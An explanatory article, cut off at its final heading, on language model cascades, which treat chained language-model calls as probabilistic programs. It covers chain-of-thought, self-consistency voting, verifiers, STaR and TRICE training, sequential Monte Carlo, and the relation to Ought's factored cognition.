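# Language Model Cascades: Chained Model Calls as Probabilistic Programs

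## What a language model cascade is

A language model cascade is a program that calls a language model one or more times, passes the resulting text to later steps, and treats each piece of text as a random variable. Dohan, Xu and colleagues introduced the term in *Language Model Cascades*, a short position paper for the "Beyond Bayes" workshop at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

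Before this paper, researchers had found several ways to get better answers from a language model without building a better model. Some had the model write out its working before the answer. Others called it several times with different instructions, trained a separate model to check its solutions, or connected it to a calculator. Each technique had its own description and code. Language Model Cascades argues that all of them are probabilistic programs whose variables hold text, and that a single framework would let people develop general procedures for drawing inferences, tuning models and choosing prompts, instead of inventing new ones for each technique. The paper includes only one small experiment.

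Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research organisation that worked on splitting hard questions into small tasks, is one of eleven people thanked in the acknowledgements for helpful discussions. He and Noah Goodman had created WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language, in 2014.

### Sampling and observing

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of a whole string y₁ … yₙ after a prompt x:

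p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A language model is a conditional distribution over strings. Drawing one token at a time produces a random string from that distribution. Changing the prompt changes the distribution, so one model can fill several roles in the same program.

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two added kinds of statement. A *sample* statement draws a value at random from a distribution, and an *observe* statement fixes a variable to a known value or requires some condition to hold. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) takes this definition from earlier work, and *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026), which is about generating code with language models, uses it too.

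*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a minimal example. A program samples two fair coins, observes that at least one came up heads, and returns both. Without the observation, there are four equally likely results. The observe statement blocks every run that gives two tails, which leaves three results with probability 1/3 each, so the probability that the first coin is heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The 2/3 follows from the sampling steps and the observation, so the programmer doesn't have to calculate it and write it into the program.

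Most programming languages can draw random numbers, but van de Meent and colleagues stress that they lack a way to condition on observations, without which a program is only a simulator. Similarly, a script that feeds the output of one model call into the next is a simulator of text. It becomes a probabilistic program in the full sense once its user can fix any variable and ask how the others are then distributed.

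A graphical model is a drawing of such a program's variables. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second variable's distribution depends directly on the first variable's value. The probability of a complete set of values is the product of each node's probability given the nodes that point to it. Forward sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each variable's value after those of the variables it depends on. For a chain of prompts, this means running the script from top to bottom.

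### A program with a question, a thought and an answer

Dohan and colleagues define a cascade as "a probabilistic program that includes string-valued random variables, sampled from an LM", where LM stands for language model. Their basic example has three variables. In simplified notation it reads:

```
question = sample("question")
thought  = sample("thought", using: question)
answer   = sample("answer", using: question, thought)
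return answer
```

The first line creates a variable named "question". If the user doesn't supply a question, the model generates one. Normally, the user marks this variable as observed and supplies the question, and the rest of the program uses that text.

The second line builds a prompt from the question and samples a string from the model, called the thought, which is the intermediate text between question and answer. The third line combines the question and thought into a new prompt and samples the answer. The last line returns only the answer, but the thought remains in the trace, which records every value from the run.

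The original is in Python, and each sampling line hands control to a library, which either calls the language model or inserts an observed value. The names in quotation marks let a user refer to a variable from outside the program and fix its value without rewriting the code. The prompts may also contain a few complete triples of question, thought and answer as examples. Fixing the question is easy because everything else comes after it, but it is much harder to fix the answer and work out which thoughts could have led to it.

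The thought variable covers two techniques that were new at the time. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They expected this to help because a model does a fixed amount of computation on each pass, however hard the problem, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and a place to store partial results. With four worked examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. Six of these researchers later co-wrote the cascades paper.

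In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without further training by placing a few worked solutions in the prompt. Eight were enough for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. As cascades, the two techniques are the same program, except that the model acquires its distribution over thoughts from examples in the prompt rather than from extra training.

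### Adding up over thoughts

Write Q for the question, T for the thought and A for the answer. The program's second and third lines give the probability of a particular thought followed by a particular answer:

p(A, T | Q) = p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)

Someone who wants the answer usually does not care which thought produced it. Each run contains exactly one thought, so the ways of reaching answer A through different thoughts never overlap, and their probabilities add:

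p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)

Statisticians call this marginalising over T, and call T a latent, or hidden, variable. The thought is hidden only in this technical sense, since anyone can read it in the trace.

This way of treating reasoning has since become common. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey, defines reasoning in language models partly as generation through a hidden reasoning trace. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write down the same sum for models trained to think at length before answering. They distinguish this sum, which is the probability of an answer when the model thinks first, from the probability that the same model gives to the answer when it must reply at once, which can be different.

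Nobody can compute the sum directly, because T ranges over all possible strings, so in practice people approximate it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of length 100, and the model would have to evaluate each one separately. Zhou and colleagues note that a single thinking trace may run to thousands of tokens.

A cheap approximation is to look for the single most probable thought and keep only that. Dohan and colleagues describe this as the most common approach in 2022, usually by beam search, a procedure that extends a handful of the most probable partial strings and drops the rest. It works well if one thought holds nearly all of the probability, or if all the likely thoughts point to the same answer. It can fail otherwise, as a case with only two possible thoughts shows:

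| | Probability of the thought | "Yes" given the thought | Share going to "yes" | Share going to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Thought 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Thought 1 is the more likely thought, at 0.6, and given that thought, "no" is more likely than "yes", by 0.7 to 0.3. Summing over both thoughts makes "yes" the more likely answer, at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. Searching for the most probable pair of thought and answer would still return "no", because the best pair is thought 1 with "no", at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

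Self-consistency is a better approximation for cases like this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sample the chain many times, discard the thoughts and take the most frequent answer. This estimates the sum because each run samples a thought and then an answer according to the model's probabilities. The answers alone are therefore samples from p(A | Q), and their frequencies approach the true probabilities as the number of runs grows.

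The number of runs needed depends on how close the answers' probabilities are. In the two-thought example, 40 runs would give "yes" a majority only about 64% of the time and "no" a majority about a quarter of the time, with ties making up the rest. With 1,000 runs, "yes" would get a majority more than 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. Voting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single chain built from the most likely token at each step. UL2, a weaker model, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the probability of the whole string lowered PaLM's score to 59.9%. The probability view suggests that this weighting could hurt because likely strings already appear more often in a random sample, so the weighting counts their probability twice. The unweighted vote does not match the formula exactly, because the sampling settings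 for PaLM favoured likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. The vote therefore estimates the sum for a somewhat sharpened version of the model.

The winning answer can still be wrong, because the sum describes what the model tends to conclude, and a model can be consistently wrong. Wang and colleagues also rely on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. The gains on their benchmarks support it for arithmetic and commonsense questions. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Forty essays would all be different strings, so each would get one vote unless someone supplied a test of whether two essays agree.

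### Loops and tools

A chain of three variables is easy to draw as a fixed diagram, so program notation adds little. The notation becomes useful when the number of steps depends on the model's output. Van de Meent and colleagues distinguish languages whose programs always compile to a finite graph from languages in which some programs do not.

Dohan and colleagues use selection-inference, a method from DeepMind, as their example of a loop. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, found that language models handle single steps of logic fairly well but struggle to chain them. The researchers therefore split each step into two calls. A selection call picks out relevant facts, for example that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice. An inference call derives a new fact from these, that Emily is afraid of mice, which is added to the facts available in the next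 round. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its score across ten logic tasks and beat a model forty times its size that answered directly.

In the cascade version the calls receive the following text:

| Call | Text it receives | Text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The facts, all deductions so far, and the question | A subset of the facts and deductions |
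| Inference | The selection only | One new deduction |
| Stop | The question and the deductions | Whether to leave the loop |
| Answer | The question and the deductions | The final answer |

The inference call never receives the question, so it can't directly adjust a deduction to reach a convenient answer. This restriction comes from Creswell and colleagues, who ran a fixed number of rounds, took the last inference as the answer, and left the question of when to stop for later work. The cascade adds a stopping decision, which the program samples from the model as another string. Ordinary code reads that string and either repeats the loop or exits it.

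The number of variables is therefore random. Counting the facts and the question, a run creates six strings if it stops after one round and eighteen if it uses all five permitted rounds. Because of the five-round limit, a finite graph could still include every possible round, with some nodes left unused in shorter runs. Without the limit, no finite graph could cover every possible run, though the program would stay the same length.

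The translation also drops a safeguard against made-up facts. Creswell and colleagues found that when a model wrote out its selection freely, it often made facts up, so they had it score the existing facts and took the highest-scoring one. The program in the cascades paper has the same graph but samples the selection as free text, without checking that the selected facts were in the original list.

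Tools are simpler to include. If a model writes an arithmetic expression, the program can pass it to a calculator and put the result into the next prompt. The calculator is an ordinary function call, and in terms of probability its output is a variable with only one possible value once the input is known. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google that builds on the 2022 idea, explicitly treats tools this way. In one of its programs, a model reads a mathematics question, writes its reasoning and then writes a formal expression, which a fixed function evaluates. The reasoning and the expression each have a spread of possible values, while the function puts all the probability on a single result for a given expression.

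The program can run a web search, but it cannot compute the probability of the results it gets back, although it can do this for a string from a language model. For such cases, Dohan and colleagues point to simulation-based inference, a family of statistical methods for processes that we can run but whose probabilities we cannot calculate.

### The other meaning of "cascade"

In much of the literature, a "cascade" is a way of saving money in which a small, cheap model tries each query first and a larger model takes over only if the first answer looks unreliable. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used "LLM cascade" in this sense and reported matching the best single model of the time at up to 98% lower cost. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes cascading from routing, in which a system chooses one model based on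 the query before any model has answered. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the same way and studies how to limit the share of queries for which a chain of three models accepts a wrong answer.

This kind of cascade is meant to reduce cost. If the small model costs 1 unit per query, the large one costs 10, and the system passes a fifth of queries to the large one, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units, against 10 for always using the large model. The hard part is the deferral rule, which decides when to pass a query on. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) studied such rules in a paper whose title also begins *Language Model Cascades*. They found that the probability of the small model's whole answer is a poor guide to when to defer, because longer answers have lower probabilities whatever their quality.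 They also list the 2022 paper among works on cost-saving cascades, so a search for the term will turn up both meanings.

The two ideas overlap. One can write a cost-saving cascade as a probabilistic program that samples an answer from the small model, compares a confidence score with a threshold, and samples from the large model if the score is too low. But not every probabilistic program that calls language models is a cost-saving cascade. The question-thought-answer program may use a single model throughout, never defers to another model, and usually costs more than asking for the answer directly.

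## Conditioning a cascade on checked or known results

Running a cascade forward shows what a language model tends to answer. But people often know something about a later variable. A training set may supply the right answer, or a checker may have approved the working. Conditioning uses that knowledge to infer the earlier text. When the answer is known, Bayes' rule gives the distribution over thoughts:

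p(T | Q, A) = p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q) / p(A | Q)

In the two-thought example, thought 2 starts with a probability of 0.4. Observing the answer "yes" raises this to 0.36 / 0.54, or two thirds. Sampling thoughts from the updated distribution is hard because a language model has to write the thought before there is an answer to compare it with.

### Verifiers

The answer to a new question isn't known yet, so the observation has to come from a verifier, a model or rule that judges whether a step or answer is correct. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one for GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems released in the same paper. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the labels. For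 a new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Dohan and colleagues add the verdicts to the program as variables, with Vₜ = 1 meaning that the verifier accepts step t. For a chain of N thoughts, conditioning on N acceptances gives:

p(A | Q, V₁ = … = V_N = 1) ∝ Σ_{T₁…T_N} [ ∏ₜ p(Tₜ | T₁…Tₜ₋₁, Q) · p(Vₜ = 1 | T₁…Tₜ, Q) ] · p(A | T₁…T_N, Q)

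The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each answer's probability is the right-hand side for that answer divided by the total over all possible answers. Without the V terms, the right-hand side is the ordinary sum over thoughts. The V terms multiply each chain's probability by the chance that the verifier accepts all of its steps.

Suppose that in the two-thought example the verifier accepts thought 1 with probability 0.2 and thought 2 with probability 0.8:

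| | Probability of the thought | Chance of acceptance | Share of runs accepted | Share accepted with "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| Thought 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.288 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.44 | 0.324 |

Among accepted runs, "yes" has a probability of 0.324 / 0.44, or about 0.74, up from 0.54 without the verifier.

Picking the highest-scoring sample, as Cobbe and colleagues did, differs from sampling from this posterior. With enough samples, at least one will contain thought 2, and a sample with thought 2 will then always score highest. The probability of "yes" therefore approaches 0.9 rather than 0.74. Ranking relies more heavily on the verifier than conditioning does, which is a problem if the verifier is wrong.

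### Long chains

Rejection sampling is the most direct way to condition. It runs the program, draws the verdict, and keeps the run only if the verifier accepts. In the example, 44% of runs survive, which is enough to make the method practical. But if a chain has ten steps and 44% of the runs that reach each step pass it, only 0.44¹⁰ of all runs survive, or about 1 in 3,700. Stopping each run at its first rejection saves a lot of computation, but getting one complete chain still takes about 6,600 sampled thoughts.

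Sequential Monte Carlo avoids most of this waste by running many partial traces, called particles, side by side. If there are 100 particles, the verifier accepts about 44 after the first step, and the algorithm copies survivors at random until there are 100 again. Ten steps then require generating 1,000 thoughts and normally end with 100 complete chains. If the verifier gives graded scores, each particle's expected number of copies is proportional to its score.

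These 100 chains provide less information than 100 independent samples, because many of them share the same early steps. A promising start that gets a low score may also be dropped. Dohan and colleagues called efficient inference "the core technical challenge" for cascades and cited earlier particle methods as grounds for hope.

### Filling in thoughts from known answers

Training data often contain questions and answers but no working. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, used a model's own output to fill the gap. Their procedure repeats the following steps:

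1. With a few worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a thought and an answer for each training question.
2. The program saves the thoughts that led to the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint and the model tries again. If the new thought ends in the right answer, the program saves it without the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the saved thoughts and use the result for the next round.

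With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this method scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The same model trained to answer directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a form of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when some data are missing. In STaR, the missing data are the thoughts. The expectation step fills in the missing data using the current model, and the maximization step refits the model as if those data were real.

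STaR only loosely matches expectation-maximization, where the expectation step would draw thoughts from the posterior p(T | Q, A). Dohan and colleagues describe STaR as sampling until a thought leads to the right answer, but Zelikman and colleagues made one attempt per question in each round, always choosing the most likely next token. The thoughts written with a hint also come from a different prompt, so their distribution only approximates the posterior.

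Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), three of whom co-wrote the cascades paper, credit it for the idea of treating thoughts as latent variables. Their paper, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, shows that STaR roughly maximises the average of p(A | Q), while the usual statistical objective is the average of log p(A | Q). For each question, the gradient of p(A | Q) is the gradient of log p(A | Q) multiplied by p(A | Q). If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, that question's gradient is 100 times smaller than under the usual objective, so the model tends to stop learning from hard questions.

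Their method, TRICE, keeps one thought in memory for each question. Each time a question comes up in training, the model samples a new thought, which replaces the stored one if it gives the right answer. Otherwise the stored thought stays in use, so a hard question continues to influence training once the model has solved it. The full version also makes incorrect thoughts less likely. All the methods below started from examples that the model had generated itself:

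| Method | 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR on both, and found a thought that led to the correct answer for 98.8% of GSM8K's training questions, against 80.2% for STaR. But plain rejection sampling did better than TRICE on GSM8K, so the more elaborate method is not always worth the added complexity.

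Phan and colleagues also trained a model to fill in the hidden variables directly, as Dohan and colleagues had suggested. This model, called a guide, received the question and the right answer and had to write the thought between them. In some runs the thoughts shrank until they were empty. After careful tuning, the guide wrote much the same reasoning as a model without the answer, mistakes included, and then pasted in the right answer at the end. A filter that checks only the final answer would accept such a thought. Cobbe and colleagues' training labels have the same weakness, since some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

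### Twenty Questions

The only experiment in the cascades paper is a game of Twenty Questions between two copies of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. One copy, Alice, knows a concept such as "apple". The other, Bob, asks yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. The program allows only ten questions and replaces any mention of the concept in Alice's replies with the word "concept". It rejects a conversation if Bob writes something that isn't a question or runs out of turns.

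The game suits conditioning because one could fix the outcome "Bob guesses correctly as early as possible" and infer which questions lead to it. Dohan and colleagues instead ran the program forward 50 times for each of 40 concepts and discarded the failures. They report that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but their appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, which is 27.5%. No whole number of concepts out of 40 gives 29%, and they don't explain the difference or say how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved.

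The test for success was also generous, because the concept only had to appear somewhere in Bob's question. In one example the concept was "love", and Bob won by asking whether it was "an abstract concept such as love or happiness". The experiment shows that the software can run a loop with two speakers, but it doesn't test whether better inference helps. Dohan and colleagues say in the paper that they evaluated only rejection sampling. On the project's website, they also name sequential Monte Carlo and variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, as methods the framework makes easy to use.

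### Training whole workflows

Lin and colleagues' Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades extend STaR from a single thought to a workflow with several intermediate results. Each variable has a type, such as a list of steps or an arithmetic expression, and any string that does not parse as that type gets probability zero. If a run fails or gives the wrong answer, the program tries again with the right answer among its inputs. Training on the successful traces then updates a small set of added weights for each model call.

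For a complete trace z, training maximises

L′(θ) = log p̃_θ(z) = log p_θ(z) + log Z_θ

where θ stands for the trainable weights and p̃_θ(z) is the product of the probabilities of the trace's steps. Z_θ is the total probability that every string in a run has a valid type, and p_θ(z) is p̃_θ(z) divided by Z_θ. Standard maximum likelihood would use log p_θ(z) alone, but the gradient of log Z_θ is expensive to estimate separately. Maximising the sum avoids that calculation and also pushes the model towards valid output. Lin and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the size of the gradients, the resulting error is at most proportional to 1 − Z_θ. In one test Z_θ reached about 99.5% by the ninth pass through the data, so little error remained.

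They compared the method with DSPy, a framework they used to improve a workflow's prompts without changing the model's weights. FinQA contains numerical questions about financial reports, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. In MGSM-SymPy, the answer must be an expression that a program can evaluate.

| Task | Model | Best DSPy result | Trained cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
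| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
| FinQA | Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| MGSM-SymPy | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |

Training accounts for only part of these gains. On MGSM-SymPy, the same workflow scored 69.5% before any training, so about two thirds of its lead over DSPy came from the workflow and its prompts. Training mattered much more on FinQA, where it raised the Gemma workflow from 13.0% to 36.0% in a separate comparison. On ordinary MGSM, where the answer needs no special structure, the two approaches were almost level.

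Lin and colleagues also trained a second workflow to propose intermediate results from the question and answer, much like Phan and colleagues' guide, which had pasted in answers. This raised the FinQA score from 36.0% to 41.7% and the MGSM score by only 0.2 points. The scores measure only final answers, so they do not show whether the proposed steps led to the answer or merely came before it.

People still had to design the workflows by hand. Dohan and colleagues had also suggested searching for the program itself, and *BayesFlow* (2026) does something similar. It uses a language model's knowledge of plausible workflows as the prior, treats feedback on their performance as evidence, and samples workflows from the posterior.

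### Separating the program from the inference method

Switching from majority voting to sequential Monte Carlo normally means rewriting the code around the model calls. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, ICML 2026), from IBM and Inria, lets users switch by changing a configuration setting. It adds one statement, *factor*, to an existing language for writing chains of prompts. The statement adds a number to the current run's score, which is the logarithm of the run's weight, so a factor of log 0.8 multiplies the weight by 0.8 and a factor of −∞ rules the run out.

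If run i returns the value vᵢ with score sᵢ, the program's output distribution is the limit, as the number of runs grows, of

P(v) = Σ_{i : vᵢ = v} exp(sᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Importance sampling applies this formula to a limited number of runs. It weights every run, whereas rejection sampling would discard some. If all runs have equal weight, the formula becomes majority voting. Sequential Monte Carlo pauses the particles at each factor statement, copies or drops them according to their scores, and resets the scores.

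In one example, five particles each produced a function for the centred hexagonal numbers. Three had the same wrong formula, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Only one had the right formula, but a model's judgement of each plan and an automatic code check gave that particle a weight of 0.99988.

Mandel and colleagues call PPDL the first probabilistic programming language for flows of language model calls, without citing the 2022 cascades paper. That claim is hard to accept as worded, because Dohan and colleagues had already described and released a probabilistic programming language, embedded in Python, for chains of model calls and tools. PPDL's clearer contributions are a formal semantics and working inference engines with measured results.

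The strongest of these results comes from theorem proving. The task was to solve 244 competition-style mathematics problems with proofs written for Rocq, a program that checks proofs. The model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a proof, received the checker's error messages and tried to repair the proof, with a limit of one million tokens per problem. Specialised systems had already solved up to 99% of the same benchmark in another proof language, so the experiment compares inference methods and does not test how much AI can prove.

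| Method | Particles | Problems solved, average of three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated repair | 1 | 72.7 |
| Importance sampling | 40 | 87.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 40 | 95.0 |

Running 40 attempts in parallel accounts for 15 of the additional problems. Importance sampling amounts to independent attempts here, because the search stops at the first valid proof and ignores the scores. Copying the attempts with fewer errors added 7.3 more problems. With five attempts, copying added 2.0 problems, which is within the variation between trials. Running more attempts also leaves fewer tokens for each one. A single attempt could go through up to 74 rounds of repairs, but each of 40 attempts had at most nine.

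### When the verifier is wrong

Conditioning on a verifier's approval gives the distribution of answers the verifier would approve, which may differ from the distribution of correct answers. A better inference method brings the samples closer to this posterior, but it can't correct the verifier's mistakes. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that steering "can only be as good as the information in those factors". They also avoid the word "verifier" because it suggests that whatever passes must be correct.

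One of their own results shows that weighting by scores can do worse than a single run. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a single run of gpt-oss-20b solved 20.8% of the problems. Importance sampling with five particles solved only 8.0%, even though at least one of the five programs was correct for 40.2% of the problems. The scores came from a code checker and from the same model judging its own plans and programs. The scores can't be the whole explanation, because majority voting ignores them and also did worse than a single run, at 12.5%, but weighting by them lowered the result further.

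Imperfect scores can also help. The larger gpt-oss-120b improved from 30.3% to 36.1% on the same problems with importance sampling, and IBM's granite4-small rose from 83.8% to 93.7% on GSM8K.

A short calculation shows why extra sampling can't remove a verifier's errors. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability c, the verifier accepts every correct solution, and it also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The chance that an accepted solution is correct is then

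c / (c + (1 − c) · f)

With c = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the probability that an accepted solution is correct is about 0.81. Sampling until something passes makes the system more likely to return a solution, but that solution is still wrong about 19% of the time. For a weaker model with c = 0.05 and the same verifier, the probability falls to about 0.34.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code generation. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden set. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When they also assigned a penalty to accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model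 if the penalty for an error exceeded the benefit of a success.

Ranking more samples can lower accuracy, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, and they attributed the fall to such solutions.

Mechanical proof checkers are the main exception. As Stroebl and colleagues note, a proof that passes such a checker is guaranteed correct, so f is zero and more sampling can only help. The theorem-proving system could therefore safely stop at the first accepted proof. A checker may still reject a valid proof or fail to finish checking it, but the system can then try another.

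## Factored cognition and agent scaffolds compared with cascades

Researchers were breaking reasoning into small tasks before language models could do much of that work. The non-profit Ought called the idea factored cognition and at first had people carry out the tasks. Its introductory page, *Factored Cognition*, defines the idea as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks, done by contributors "who don't know the big picture".

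The page illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes but works so fast that you receive its reply immediately. Ought calls this one-step amplification. If every copy can call on 100 more, two layers supply 10,100 helpers and three supply over a million, though nobody works for more than 15 minutes. The project aimed to find out which tasks such a tree of helpers could and could not accomplish.

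The idea comes from iterated distillation and amplification, Paul Christiano's approach to AI alignment. People record their deliberation in small, explicit steps, and a model learns to imitate them. The method then combines many calls to the model to tackle harder questions. Christiano sat on Ought's board when Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the project in a 2018 talk also titled *Factored Cognition*.

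### An experiment with human judges

Factored cognition can work only if people can judge one piece of an argument without seeing the rest. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, and had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true.

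Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. A step passed if a given percentile of its judges' estimates was above a threshold. The analysis covered 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Ought chose both values after seeing the data, separately for each type of tree, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| Content of the tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
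|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Evidence helped, but Ought acknowledges that the results do not show whether the layer of subclaims added anything. Some judges of the larger trees also saw more text.

The scores were also sensitive to the settings, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The 69% came from using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a step failed if even one judge scored it much below 23%. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

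Ought then examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the settings. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation, so the restricted context left out what the judges needed. Ought suggested larger trees and rebuttals in the critic's own words, but had not tried either.

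### Stuhlmüller's earlier work

Stuhlmüller, a cofounder of Ought and one of the experiment's researchers, had earlier worked on probabilistic programming. ML Anthology's *Stuhlmueller, Andreas* lists two 2011 papers he wrote with David Wingate, Noah Goodman and others, on implementing probabilistic programming languages and on efficient inference in them. In *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014), Goodman and Stuhlmüller built the language WebPPL step by step, including particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo.

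Stuhlmüller's 2015 MIT thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, used probabilistic programs to model human thought, including how people reason about each other's reasoning. He also developed three inference algorithms, one of which learns an inverse model that goes quickly from an observation to its likely causes. Dohan and colleagues later proposed using language models in much the same way, to fill in a cascade's unknown variables.

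Despite this history, there is little evidence that cascades are Ought's idea in probabilistic notation. Dohan and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller for discussions, but their main text never mentions factored cognition. It does mention a related proposal from alignment research, Eliciting Latent Knowledge, which suggests making a model's hidden variables explicit to improve safety.

Ought's paper *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) includes the cascades paper in a literature review written by Stuhlmüller, so Ought knew of the work. The review covers process supervision, which means checking or rewarding the steps of reasoning as well as the result. It classes the cascades paper as a workflow, a framework for organising earlier work and a tool, but not as a new way to split up tasks or as theory.

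### The same program with different additions

*Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) teaches programmers to write factored cognition as Python programs called recipes. In its central recipe, a model receives a question and writes two to five subquestions that make sense on their own. Separate calls answer them, and a final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers. A depth setting lets subquestions have subquestions of their own.

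The model's answer to a question about creatine's effect on cognition, without subquestions, was that creatine helps people with Alzheimer's disease. With one layer of subquestions, its answer was that the evidence was mixed. This example illustrates the recipe but doesn't test its accuracy.

The same recipe is a cascade. Write Q for the question, S₁ … Sₖ for the subquestions, B₁ … Bₖ for their answers and A for the final answer. With one layer of subquestions, the probability of a run is:

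p(S, B, A | Q) = p(S | Q) · ∏ᵢ p(Bᵢ | Sᵢ) · p(A | Q, S, B)

In the middle term, each answer Bᵢ depends only on its own subquestion, which is how factored cognition limits context. The graph therefore has no arrow to Bᵢ from the original question or the other answers. A cascade can omit such arrows, as selection-inference does, but the definition doesn't require it. The verifiers that Dohan and colleagues describe read the question and every step so far, whereas Ought's judges read one step.

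The cascade view adds a joint distribution over the whole run, which makes conditioning possible. The Primer's recipes for subquestions, debate and checking all run forward. Conditioning can undo some of the separation that factored cognition creates. Suppose, as in the two-coin program, that two helpers each answer "yes" independently with probability 1/2, and the final answer is "yes" if at least one of them does. Given a final "yes", the helpers' answers are no longer independent, because if one answered "no", the other must have answered "yes". A system that keeps only runs with an approved final answer therefore favours certain combinations of subanswers, even though no helper saw another's work.

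Dohan and colleagues wanted general procedures for inference, tuning and choosing prompts, whereas Ought released its tools in 2022 to advance process supervision.

### ICE and the placebo study

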